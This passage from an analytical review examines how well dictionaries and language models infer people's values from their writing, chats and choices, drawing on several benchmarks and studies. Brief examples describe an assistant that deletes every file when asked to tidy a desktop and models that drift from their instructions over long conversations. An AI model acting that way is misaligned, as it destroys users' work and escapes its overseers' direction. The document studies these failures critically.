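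For seven of the ten values, Ponizovskiy and colleagues found consistent correlations between the values read from people's texts and the same people's questionnaire answers. They reported correlations of 0.1 to 0.4, though later papers put the highest figure at 0.31 or 0.33. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10 per cent of the differences between people. According to *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, the average correlation over all ten values was 0.16 for essays in which people described their values and only 0.07 for Facebook updates.

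Other researchers had tried to predict questionnaire scores from many categories of words at once. In a 2014 study of 799 Reddit users, which Ponizovskiy and colleagues review, no single category's correlation with a value exceeded 0.18. Together, the categories explained 13.8 to 18.2 per cent of the differences between people, equivalent to correlations of 0.37 to 0.43. That would be almost as good as an acquaintance's rating. But a model with many categories also fits chance patterns in its training data. With 799 people, we would expect 60 categories unrelated to their scores to explain about 7.5 per cent of the differences (60/798) by chance. A fairer test uses people the model has not seen. Another 2014 study trained a model on texts by paid online workers and applied it to the tweets of 256 other people, where its agreement with their questionnaires was only 0.026.

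*Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* studied three groups of psychology students in New Zealand. Each group did a different writing task, and all the students filled in a 57-item Schwartz questionnaire. The researchers scored the texts with the dictionary.

| What the students wrote | Students | Average length | Average correlation over ten values | Highest correlation |
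|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive experience and one great challenge | 106 | 490 words | 0.07 | Tradition, 0.16 |
| Seven memories central to their lives | 152 | 1,999 words | 0.12 | Universalism and stimulation, 0.25 |
| Stories about four ambiguous pictures | 150 | 304 words | 0.01 | Benevolence, 0.15 |

The pictures showed scenes such as a boxer and a couple by a river. Psychologists have long used such pictures in the hope that people will project their own motives onto the characters. They can explain the correlation of 0.01 by arguing that these stories reveal motives that people don't report in questionnaires. They may be right, but the correlation would also be near zero if the stories revealed nothing about the writer.

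The scores also had poor discriminant validity. Among the students who wrote down seven memories, the text score for achievement correlated more closely with how they rated hedonism (0.27) than with how they rated achievement (0.23). The text score for conformity correlated most highly with the rating for self-direction (0.17), which is on the opposite side of the circle.

Word counting scores "I don't think integrity is important" the same as "I think integrity is important". A Chinese version of the dictionary, described in *From Affect to Values*, corrects for this by subtracting value words in negative sentences. The study's 230 participants also wrote about their guiding principles, which should have made the task easier. Even so, the ten correlations with their questionnaires averaged 0.07, ranging from −0.11 for security to 0.19 for stimulation, and only five were significant. Missing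 negations therefore can't have been the main problem with word counting.

### Why stories over-represent achievement

Achievement ranked second among the ten values in the students' stories about a positive experience and a challenge, but only fifth in their questionnaires. The writing task probably caused much of this difference. People who describe a great challenge usually explain how they overcame it, and often mention a passed exam, a won match or a finished course as proof. Their stories are therefore likely to contain achievement words whether or not they care much about success.

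The students who chose their own seven memories were not asked to write about a challenge, but achievement still ranked third in their texts, compared with sixth in their questionnaires. The researchers suggest that life stories in general tend to be about solving problems. Universalism showed the opposite pattern in the first study, where students rated it third but it ranked sixth in their stories, presumably because people who care about equality or nature seldom need to mention these concerns when they describe a hard year at school.

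The dictionary also distorts the scores, because it has 140 words for self-direction and only 85 for security. More words can therefore count toward self-direction than toward security, whatever the writer values.

If such errors raise everyone's achievement score by the same amount, they distort how each writer's values rank against one another but don't affect comparisons between writers, as with shared errors in questionnaires. An AI assistant could easily make the same mistake, because people mostly write to it about deadlines, drafts and things they need to finish, so nearly all its users may look ambitious.

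### The chance of ordering two people correctly

Converting a correlation into odds makes it easier to judge. Pick two people at random. How often will the one with the higher text score for a value also have the higher questionnaire score? If the two scores are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of them, the chance is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

where *r* is the correlation and the angle is in radians.

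The formula comes from the differences between two people's scores. Across random pairs of people, the difference in text scores and the difference in questionnaire scores also correlate at *r*. We can draw the two measures as lines on a flat surface with an angle of arccos(*r*) between them, and each pair of people as an arrow that is equally likely to point in any direction. The measures put the pair in opposite orders for a share arccos(*r*)/π of all directions. This share is one half when *r* is 0 and the lines are at right angles, and it falls to zero when *r* is 1 and the lines coincide. Subtracting the share from 1 gives the formula.

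| Correlation | Example | Chance of the correct order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Stories about pictures, average | 50% |
| 0.07 | Facebook updates, average | 52% |
| 0.12 | Seven memories, average | 54% |
| 0.31 | Essays about values, best single value | 60% |
| 0.47 | Acquaintances' ratings | 66% |

Given 2,000 words about the most important events in two people's lives, the dictionary would rank the two people correctly on a typical value only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

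These percentages are approximate, because word counts don't follow a bell curve. In the first New Zealand study, students used an average of 0.52 tradition words each, so at least 48 per cent of them must have used none. In at least 23 per cent of random pairs, neither student used one, so the program could not rank them. The correlation of 0.16 for tradition may depend heavily on a few students who wrote about religion or custom at length.

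### A month of chat with a language model

Unlike the dictionary, a language model can interpret a word in context. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether this is enough to recover people's questionnaire answers from casual conversation. Twenty people in their twenties, from 15 cultural backgrounds, texted with a chatbot called Day for about a month. Day was instructed to behave like a curious friend, with no mention of values. On average, participants sent 159 messages and spent 3.3 hours chatting. A language model then used each person's chats to predict that person's answers to all 57 questions of the PVQ-RR.

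The model gave the same answer as the person 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6 per cent of the time. Random guesses would match exactly about 17 per cent of the time and come within one point 33 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on how people answered. Yun and colleagues also report a rank correlation of about 0.58 "at the value level" and call the agreement moderate. The model's answers to questions about the same value were about as consistent as people's own, with a median Cronbach's alpha of 0.78 against 0.72. This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that is wrong about someone's values will repeat the error across all three questions.

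The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition, perhaps because people chatting with a new friend talk more about their plans than their customs. It often treated a participant's silence on a topic as a lack of interest. One participant had answered 5 to the question about wanting a secure and stable country, but the model answered 2 because the subject had never come up. Another gave 6 for caring about nature and expected the model to infer this from his remarks on meditation, but the model answered 2.

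At other times, the model drew conclusions from very little. It cited one participant's cheap kebab lunch as a sign that he didn't care about being wealthy. It gave a second participant 5 for wanting power over people because he enjoyed provoking interesting reactions from the chatbot, but he had given himself 2. Some indirect inferences were right. The model matched a third participant's answer of 5 on national security by combining his interest in strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school.

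Predictions based on weak evidence should be cautious. If text scores correlate with questionnaire scores at 0.25, the best prediction for someone whose text scores two standard deviations above average is a questionnaire score only half a standard deviation above average. The model's predictions were often much less cautious. One participant answered 3 to a question about avoiding shame, but the model predicted a 6 with 95 per cent confidence because she had joked about being "embarrassed to exist".

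Yun and colleagues also showed participants two charts of their values, one from their questionnaire and one from the model, without saying which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the questionnaire chart represented them better. Of the five who preferred the model's chart, one had misread some survey questions, and another thought that Korean respondents, herself included, tend to pick answers in the middle. The participants' preference is not an independent check on the questionnaire, because people who have a mistaken picture of themselves will probably express it in the questionnaire and then recognise it in the chart.

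### Guessing the average person

A program that gives everyone the same typical profile, with high benevolence and low power, can get impressive results without reading anything they wrote. The table shows invented centred scores for three users and their average.

| | Benevolence | Security | Tradition | Power | Rank correlation with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | +1.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | 1.00 |
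| Farid | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −1.6 | 0.80 |
| Grace | +1.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +0.1 | 0.40 |
| Average | +1.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 | |

A program that predicts the bottom row for every user has an average rank correlation of 0.73 with the users' real priorities, and 11 of its 12 predictions are within one point. But it can't identify who cares most about tradition, because it gives all three people a tradition score of −0.2. If it managed their calendars, it would treat a religious holiday the same way for Farid, who cares a good deal about tradition, and Grace, who cares very little.

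The New Zealand studies show the same thing in real data. Across the values, the students' average text scores correlated with their average questionnaire scores at 0.62, 0.57 and 0.52 in the three studies, although the average correlations for individual students were only 0.07, 0.12 and 0.01. The dictionary's scores for the picture stories reflected a fair part of what students in general care about, but almost nothing about any particular student.

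This makes the figure of 0.58 from the chatbot study hard to interpret. Whether it compares each person's 19 values, everyone's scores pooled together, or the averages for the group, it gives credit for knowing which values are generally popular. The New Zealand questionnaires suggest how much credit. Suppose a program had predicted the group average for every student in the second study. Across all the students' centred scores, its correlation with the truth would have been

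√(variance between values / total variance) = √(0.569 / (0.569 + 0.515)) ≈ 0.72.

The first part of the total is how much the ten averages differ from one another, and the second is how much students differ from those averages. The other two studies give 0.66 and 0.65, so all three figures are higher than 0.58. The comparison is rough because Yun and colleagues used 19 narrower values, a rank correlation and a more varied group of people. Still, 0.58 alone is not evidence that the model learned anything about individuals.

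Their results for single values are more informative. They report a weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for graded answers that penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. A model that always gave the same answer for a value would score 0, however popular that value was.

| Value | Answers within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction–thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |
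| Benevolence–dependability | 79.4% | 0.24 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |

The model was usually close to the right answer on self-direction–thought, but it told people apart no better than chance. It was close less often on humility, the value on which it distinguished people best. The average kappa over all 19 values was 0.25, which suggests, but does not quite prove, that the model learned something about individuals. Each kappa combines three questions, so if people usually agree with one humility question more than another, a model could score above 0 by predicting that difference, without any information about a particular person.

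Correlating people's scores on one value at a time, as the dictionary studies did, rules out the average profile as an explanation for a match, but not stereotypes about groups. Suppose women score 0.3 standard deviations higher than men on benevolence. In a group with equal numbers of each, the scores from a program that detected only the writer's sex would have a correlation of 0.15 with people's benevolence scores, more than the dictionary's average for 2,000 words of memories. Researchers can check for this by testing whether a program also ranks women correctly against other women, and men against other men.

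They can also compare the program with a simple baseline that uses only group membership. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) did this for a related task, in which language models predicted individuals' survey answers without reading anything those people had written. On the World Values Survey, every model was 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points less accurate than a baseline that used only demographics, even though the models had presumably learned a great deal about human values in general.

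The chatbot study also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 6, how much they resembled the answers a model had written on their behalf to questions such as "What does love mean to you?" Answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, and answers based on random values averaged 3.70. But a random profile may put power above kindness, which few people do. The study did not include answers based on an average profile, which would have been a harder comparison.

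### One person in several conversations

The values a program infers for a person depend on which messages it reads, even if it reads every message correctly. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) measured this with 79 real chat logs from 18 people. For each person, a language model rated the ten Schwartz values separately in conversations with different friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. A simple program then used the values in a new conversation to identify which chat it came from, and was right 36.8 per cent of the time, against 23.0 per cent by chance.

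One participant led one group project and was an ordinary member of another. His messages showed more power and less benevolence in the project he led, and he attributed the difference to what each role required. A system that read only his messages as leader would probably overestimate how much he values power.

Before seeing any results, participants also said whether they showed more of a given value in one chat than in another. Excluding neutral answers, 71.2 per cent of their responses agreed with the direction the model had found. Koo and colleagues asked only about the largest differences the model had found for each person, so agreement on smaller ones could be lower. The average profile can't explain this result, because each question compared the same value in the same person across two chats. Stereotypes about relationships might explain it, since anyone could guess that people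 show more achievement with a boss than with a cousin. The right baseline would be a model given only the labels "boss" and "cousin".

These participants judged how they come across, which is closer to the values they express than to the values they hold. They had also filled in a Schwartz questionnaire, but Koo and colleagues do not report how well their answers matched the profiles. One participant said, "I value Achievement way more than I expressed in conversations." Others said they had their most important conversations by phone or in person. The researchers warn against assuming that expressed values are an imperfect measure of an underlying trait.

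Their system does avoid one of the chatbot study's errors, because the model can answer "no data" when a conversation contains no evidence about a value. In early tests without this option, models gave low ratings to values that people had not discussed. However, the option leaves gaps in the profile, and a system that has to act must fill them. The typical score is a sensible choice, but it should not count as something the system learned about the user.

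### Better models and better texts

Defenders of value inference can reply that most of this evidence is out of date. A dictionary from 2020 can't recognise a joke, and language models have improved greatly even since the chatbot study in summer 2025. Research on personality gives this reply some support. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compared several kinds of program that scored people's answers to open-ended questions. Scores from fine-tuned language models agreed best with self-reports, while those from language models without task-specific training agreed worst. If the same holds for values, the results Yun and colleagues got by prompting a model to read someone's chats may understate what a model could do after training on other people's texts and questionnaires.

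However, not every reported improvement is evidence of better inference about individuals. *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the posts of 1,000 people. GPT-4's personality scores were distributed more like people's self-reports, but a model can get the distribution right while giving the scores to the wrong people. Both models also underestimated agreeableness and conscientiousness and overestimated neuroticism.

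The chatbot study's average kappa of 0.25 is probably the best sign that language models do better than dictionaries on values. If this were a correlation between people, it would mean ordering two people correctly 58 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the dictionary's best average in New Zealand. The true figure could be higher, since weighted kappa also penalises a model for being consistently too high or too low, which does not affect the order. But with 20 people, the result for any one value is very uncertain. A correlation of 0.25 in a group that small is compatible with a true correlation from −0.22 to 0.62. *From Affect to Values* reports needing 193 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20. Tests of language models on that scale, with the writers' own value questionnaires as the standard, are hard to find.

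Another part of the defence is that longer texts would help. The average correlation was higher for students who wrote 2,000 words than for those who wrote 490, though they were different students doing a different task. More text reduces random error, but that can raise the correlation only so far. By the same correction for random error, an unlimited supply of similar memories would raise the average correlation from 0.12 to about 0.17 if the word counts have a reliability of 0.50, and to 0.27 if their reliability is only 0.20. Both are well below the 0.47 for an acquaintance. Closing the rest of the gap would require a better reader or a different kind of text.

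Interviews seem promising because the interviewer can ask about subjects that people would not raise themselves. According to *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, earlier studies that used interviews and other long conversations predicted personality better than studies of social media posts. Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) had language models identify the main Schwartz values in twelve two-hour interviews with residents of China. They worked from the interviews instead of questionnaires, so their results are better evidence of the values people expressed than of the values they held.

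Asking people to write directly about their values produced the dictionary's best results in English, but not in Chinese. It also loses part of the advantage of inference, because a user could fill in a questionnaire in about the time it takes to write such an essay. The most useful text for an AI system would be something users write anyway that shows what they care about, such as an explanation of why they rejected a suggestion.

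Researchers could test whether the reader or the text limits accuracy by giving the same chats to a current language model and to people trained in Schwartz's theory. If the model matched the writers' questionnaire answers much better than the human readers did, that would show that better models help. If both did poorly while the writers' friends did well, the chats probably lack the necessary information, and the system would have to ask the writers for it.

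## Whether models find the value behind choices and instructions

If a user asks an AI system to clean up a computer desktop and it deletes every file, it has arguably done what the user said. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public guidelines for its models, gives this as an example of a system pursuing the wrong objective. Anyone can see the mistake without knowing the user, because nearly everyone who wants a tidy desktop also wants to keep their files.

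*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives more detailed advice on how to read a request. It asks the model to consider the user's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", the final goals behind the request, and any background standards the user might never think to mention. For example, someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work and to stay in the same programming language. The model should look for the "most plausible interpretation" without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

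OpenAI revised its guidelines in October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcements, lists five values in the new version, beginning with "faithfulness to human intent". It also mentions clearer guidance on judgement in unfamiliar situations.

In another of Anthropic's examples, an airline tells its customer service assistant not to discuss current weather conditions, even if a customer asks, and gives no reason. Askell and colleagues suggest that a new employee would probably assume the airline doesn't want to appear to give authoritative advice about delays. The assistant can obey the instruction without knowing whether this is right. But suppose a passenger writes that a flood has closed the road to the airport and asks whether there is another way in. The assistant can help if the airline is worried only about predicting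 delays, but should refer the passenger to someone else if the airline wants to avoid giving any information it hasn't verified. The airline, which is the overseer here, hasn't said which it wants, so the assistant has to infer it.

### A value tied to a surface feature

The most direct test of whether models can infer values uses choices instead of instructions. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the test with the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that noticed only their specialty might recommend family doctors who don't explain treatments and overlook a surgeon who does.

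The benchmark recreates this situation with invented users who choose between AI agents. Each user always prefers options that combine one value with one surface feature, (v₁, s₁), to options that combine a different value with the opposite feature, (v₂, s₂). The test question then swaps the features and offers a choice between (v₁, s₂) and (v₂, s₁). A model is following the value if it predicts that the user will choose (v₁, s₂), and the feature if it predicts (v₂, s₁).

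In one example, a user wants an AI agent to help with legal work. The user repeatedly chooses agents that try to avoid harm and send frequent updates over agents that correct past errors and send few updates. The model must then predict whether the user will choose an agent that tries to avoid harm but sends few updates, or one that corrects past errors and sends frequent updates.

Five of the 11 values in the benchmark are Schwartz values, and the other six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and justice. Ashkinaze and colleagues rewrote all 11 as rules for AI agents. Tradition, for instance, became a rule that the agent should respect traditional culture and religion. The benchmark is therefore more about what people want from an AI agent than about the goals that guide their own lives. For the surface features, GPT-4o proposed pairs such as formal and informal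 address. The researchers kept 20 that crowdworkers considered shallow, relevant to many uses of AI, and unlikely to have an option most people would prefer.

The 400 combinations of these values and features covered eight fields, including healthcare, law and finance. Each model answered ten questions about each combination after seeing a few examples of the user's choices, ten more after 20, and ten more after 40, for a total of 12,000 questions.

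### Scores below chance

The score is the share of answers that follow the value rather than the feature, so guessing would score 0.5. All nine models scored below 0.5, with an average of 0.30.

| Model | Standard prompt | Told to follow the user's values | Told to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
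| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| All nine | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The number of examples made almost no difference. The average was 0.31 with the fewest examples (the paper gives both four and five as the number) and 0.30 with either 20 or 40.

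Larger models did slightly worse overall, but the results are too mixed to show that size hurts performance. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared five pairs of models, each with a larger and a smaller model from the same family, and the smaller one scored higher in three. The biggest difference was between the two Llama models, while the larger Gemini model beat the smaller one.

Which value was being tested mattered more. Models followed tradition in 51 per cent of cases and universalism in 42 per cent, and did worst on honesty and self-improvement. They also tended to follow the value on the same questions. On average, any two models gave the same answer 74 per cent of the time, whereas two models that each followed the value in a random 30 per cent of cases would agree only 58 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Some questions must therefore lead most models to choose the value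 and others lead them to choose the feature, so the scores depend partly on how the options are worded.

### What the score measures

A score below chance suggests that models misread the users. But the examples give no reason to prefer the value to the feature, since the user's choices fit both perfectly. By Bayes' rule, a perfect reasoner would update its view like this:

odds after the examples = odds before × (probability of the choices if the user follows the value / probability of the choices if the user follows the feature).

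Both explanations predict every choice equally well, so additional examples never change the odds between them. A perfect reasoner would score the same with 40 examples as with five, and the models' scores were roughly the same too. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that more examples did not help the models, but no reasoner could have used those examples to tell the explanations apart. The score shows which explanation a model assumes when the evidence fits both equally well. This is a small case of a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved exists for behaviour in general.

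The assumption still matters, because a system that assumes wrongly will send the patient to the wrong doctors. But following the feature isn't always wrong. Someone choosing software for a law firm might well care more about how often it interrupts them than about whether it prioritizes avoiding harm over correcting errors. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores.

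The options also make features easier to see than values, because the prompt for writing them prohibited naming the values but not the features. In the legal example, the options mention "frequent updates", but the model has to infer that an agent is avoiding harm. The test question in that example also doesn't separate the values cleanly. The option meant to represent correcting past errors describes an agent that resolves "potential communication errors" in legal correspondence. Finding errors before a letter goes out is also a way to avoid harm, so a careful reader could choose this option because of the user's value.

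A test with a correct answer would include a few choices in which the value and the feature point in different directions. Suppose a model initially gives the value a 30 per cent chance of being the right explanation, and users follow whatever guides them in 90 per cent of their choices. If the user then gives up the preferred feature once to keep the value, the probability should rise to 79 per cent:

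(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

After four such choices, the value would be almost certain, so a model that still followed the feature would be reasoning badly. But the models in the benchmark may only have started from a different assumption.

### When the value has a name

One of the follow-up experiments does have a correct answer, because Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to base their predictions on "the user's underlying values and not their shallow preferences". The average score still rose only from 0.30 to 0.33. This small gain is the study's best evidence that the models failed at something, and the initial assumption alone can't explain it.

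Ashkinaze and colleagues think models struggle to work out which value lies behind a pattern of choices. They point to two checks in which models did well once the values were named. The first check named the value a user preferred and asked which of two options the user would choose. People gave the expected answer 91 per cent of the time and models 95.3 per cent. The second named the value and the feature in each option and asked which option was which. People were right 98 per cent of the time and models 98.7 per cent.

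The matching check is little evidence that models recognize values, because they can solve it using the features alone. A model told that one option combines avoiding harm with frequent feedback can find that option by looking only for frequent feedback. The prediction check is more informative because it named only the value. But the value and the feature conflict in the main test, and they never did in either check. Researchers could test this by naming the user's value and then offering the swapped options. If models then followed the value, their difficulty would be inferring it from the examples. If they still followed the feature, they would be giving it too much weight even when they knew the value.

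Asking the models to reason first lowered the average score to 0.25. Their explanations, limited to 50 words, often mentioned the surface features. Models trained to reason at length might do better, but none of the nine was trained that way. All nine date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how models of late 2026 would perform.

Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test people on the main task, so it is hard to say how bad a score of 0.30 is. If people also followed the feature in 70 per cent of cases, the models would be interpreting the choices much as a person would, and the models' scores would reflect the difficulty of the questions.

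### Preferences that users have not stated

A system that can talk to its users can ask about their preferences instead of guessing from past choices. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find unstated preferences this way. GPT-4o played users who each had a question, such as where to eat in Mumbai, and one to three hidden preferences, such as avoiding spicy food. The tested model could ask one question per turn, for up to ten turns. After each turn it wrote a complete answer, and another copy of GPT-4o judged whether the answer satisfied all the preferences. The conversation ended as soon as an answer did.

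In the Mumbai case, GPT-4o mini asked about cuisine, then restaurant style, then dietary restrictions, which revealed the preference on the third turn. Qwen2.5, a small open model, asked about regions of India, then dishes from one region, then festivals. It did not ask about dietary restrictions until the fifth turn.

Tsaknakis and colleagues report success rates from 32 to 98 per cent across their tasks, which also included writing summaries and playing Twenty Questions. With three hidden preferences, all four models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on medical questions but only 20 to 50 per cent of the time on shopping. Success fell as the number of preferences rose, as expected, since an answer has to satisfy all of them. If a model had an independent 80 per cent chance of satisfying each preference, it would satisfy all three only 51 per cent of the time.

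The scoring is generous because the model gets up to ten attempts. If each new answer had a 20 per cent chance of satisfying the judge by luck, and these chances were independent, a model that learned nothing would succeed in 89 per cent of conversations (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Successive answers are usually similar, so luck would help less than this. Researchers could measure the effect of luck by having a model write ten answers without asking any questions.

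When the simulated users could also comment on drafts, the models did much better. In the summary task, GPT-4o mini's success rate on patents rose from 64 to 100 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's on news articles from 78 to 98 per cent. Even without such comments, the most common errors were neglecting or contradicting a preference the model had already discovered, and applying it only partly, so finding the preference was often not the main difficulty.

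These results concern preferences that users could state as soon as they got the right question from the model. A user who says "I avoid spicy foods" has not said why. If the reason is a health problem, the system should probably also avoid recommending very acidic or fatty food, but if the user just dislikes the taste, it doesn't need to. A system could therefore succeed in all of these conversations and still fail to predict what the user would want from the next meal.

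### Preferences in the wrong place

A system can also know a preference and apply it where it doesn't belong. For example, a user who has told an assistant that she likes jokes may later ask it to write a letter of condolence. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) studied such cases in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, using two existing benchmarks that label whether each stored preference should apply to the request. In one condition, models only decided which preferences applied. In another, they only wrote the response. In a third, they decided first and then wrote.

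The table shows BenchPreS benchmark results for preferences that models should have left out of their responses. Leakage is how strongly these preferences showed up in the response, rated from 1 to 10 by GPT-5.4.

| Model | Correct decisions when only deciding | Leakage when only writing | Correct decisions when doing both | Leakage when doing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 84% | 9.33 | 19% | 8.62 |
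| Ministral 3 14B | 79% | 9.04 | 66% | 6.87 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91% | 9.51 | 77% | 3.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 9.44 | 90% | 1.83 |

When Gemma only had to decide whether preferences applied, it correctly rejected 99 per cent of the unsuitable ones, but it included many of them when it only had to write a response. Making it decide before writing greatly reduced how many it included. It also led Gemma to reject more preferences that did apply, and it recognised only 64 per cent of those, compared with 88 per cent before.

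Jang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. Using a model's internal activity, a simple classifier could still tell which preferences applied while the model was preparing to write, so the information had not disappeared. They then defined a decision score for each preference,

score = log(probability of "apply") − log(probability of "suppress"),

and found that merely telling a model it would have to write an answer raised the scores. Say the score is −1 for jokes and +2 for short sentences, which the letter should have. The chance of applying them is then 27 and 88 per cent. If the prospect of writing adds 2 to both scores, the chances become 73 and 98 per cent. The model still rates short sentences as more suitable than jokes, but it will now probably use both. Subtracting a fixed amount from the scores reduced leakage while largely preserving the preferences that did apply.

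Extra reasoning did not solve the problem. With its reasoning mode on, Gemma had a leakage score of 9.57 when only writing. These models are newer than those in the Deep Value Benchmark but still much smaller than the leading ones. In both studies, models could answer a direct question about a value or preference but did not use that knowledge when the task changed.

An assistant could infer a person's value correctly and still misapply it to a new case. For example, it may learn that a nurse values evenings with her family, and be right to protect them in her own calendar. But if she then asks it to plan shifts for the whole ward, it should not quietly give her the best ones.

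### Values over a long conversation

A system that acts for someone over days or weeks must also keep to the right values as a conversation develops. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested this by directing an assistant model towards one value while a second model, playing the user, argued for the same value or the opposite one. They used ten scenarios, five that set self-direction against security and five that set universalism against power, and each conversation lasted ten turns.

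The study compared three assistant models and four ways of directing them. Two used written instructions, and the other two changed the model's internal activity directly. To track the assistant's values from turn to turn, the researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates the values in a text from a model's internal activity as the model processes it.

Without any direction, all three assistants favoured self-direction over security and universalism over power. When only the user argued for a value, the assistant tended to follow. But when the user and the assistant's directions conflicted, the value the assistant already favoured won in 39 of 48 comparisons. That value was on the user's side in half of the comparisons and on the side of the assistant's directions in the other half, so it would have won only 24 if either side had always won.

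The effect of written instructions often faded as the conversation went on. In one set of conversations, Qwen3 14B had instructions to promote self-direction while the user argued for security. Self-direction scored 2.10 higher than security on the probe in the first turn, but only 0.1 to 0.4 higher from the second turn on. Llama 3.1 8B returned to its own bias towards universalism even when its instructions and the user both promoted power. Its responses moved towards power for a few turns, but favoured universalism again by the seventh. Changing the models' internal activity had longer-lasting effects in several cases, but sometimes made the models repeat themselves endlessly.

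The probe is an imperfect measure. Its F1 score was only about 0.6, Liscio and colleagues did not check it against human judgements of the conversations, and it was trained partly on the ValueEval crowdworkers' labels. Real users may also be more persuasive or less consistent than a model playing a user. Even so, the results point to a risk for anyone who relies on value inference. A system could correctly infer that a user cares about security, record this in its instructions, and still drift back to advice that favours independence. Testing only its first reply would not reveal the change.

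### The goal of an instruction and the value behind it

Understanding an instruction's purpose is easier than knowing what the overseer would want in an unforeseen case. The table lists the two separately for instructions from the developers' documents and for the earlier calendar example. The unforeseen cases are invented.

| Instruction | Immediate goal | Unforeseen case | What would settle it |
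|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up my desktop | Fewer stray files, with nothing lost | The files include hundreds of photographs of a former partner | Whether the user cares more about keeping the past or making a fresh start |
| Edit my code so the tests don't fail | Code that works | The only quick solution sends customer data to an outside company | How the user weighs privacy against speed |
| Do not discuss current weather | No apparent advice about delays | A flood has closed the road to the airport | How the airline weighs helping passengers against avoiding blame |
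| Decline all meetings on Fridays | Free Fridays | The child's school proposes a Friday meeting | Whether Fridays are for worship, family or work |

Knowledge of people in general is usually enough to infer the goal behind an instruction. Almost everyone wants working code, so a model that has learned what most users want will rarely go wrong, even if it knows nothing about the particular user. Askell and colleagues rely on this when they tell the model to infer that a user who asks for passing tests "probably wants working code". The experiments do not directly measure whether models can infer goals this way, but they suggest that models can use a goal well once they know it. Models predicted the expected choice 95.3 per cent of the time when told the user's value, and wrote summaries that satisfied nearly every simulated user who commented on drafts.

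The values behind people's immediate goals differ from person to person, so the typical answer is much less reliable for values than for goals. Mistakes about values are also harder to notice. A user whose code doesn't run will complain within minutes, but a parent may never learn that the system turned down a school. Developers therefore get plenty of feedback about immediate goals and little about the values behind them.

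### Verdicts from real overseers

None of the four experiments asked real people what they wanted in cases their instructions had not covered. Templates determined the users' choices in the Deep Value Benchmark, language models played the users in the studies of hidden preferences and long conversations, and Jang and colleagues used the labels supplied with their benchmarks. Simulated users are useful because researchers know exactly what they are supposed to want, but they want it consistently and have no reasons beyond those in their prompts. The month-long chatbot study came closer, since real people judged what a model had written on their behalf, but none of what the model wrote was a decision about an instruction.

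A better test would start with real instructions that people have given to a system they use. Researchers would write new cases for each instruction, ask the person who gave it to decide them, and check whether a model that had read the instruction and the earlier messages made the same decisions. People should decide before they see or discuss the model's answers, because a conversation with a model can change the priorities they report.

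They should also decide some cases twice, a few weeks apart, since nobody is perfectly consistent. Suppose overseers make the same yes-or-no decision 85 per cent of the time. If each decision has the same independent chance *e* of departing from the person's settled view, then

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.85,

which gives an *e* of about 0.08. A model that knew everyone's settled view would match about 92 per cent of their decisions, so researchers should not expect 100.

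As with value profiles, the results would also need a comparison with a system that always gives the typical answer. Suppose 100 people have told a system to decline Friday meetings, and 70 of them would make an exception for the school. A system that always makes the exception is right 70 times. Another system might be right 80 times and still fail most of the people whose wishes are unusual, if it is right about 68 of the 70 but only 12 of the other 30.

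## Whether the errors are tolerable in a system that acts on them

How much error is tolerable depends on what the system does with its inferences. A system that infers its user's values correctly 80% of the time may be good enough to choose background music but far too unreliable to delete files. The tolerable error rate also depends on whether the errors are random or mostly go in one direction, because a system with directional errors becomes more certain of the wrong answer as it reads more from the user.

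### Errors with a direction

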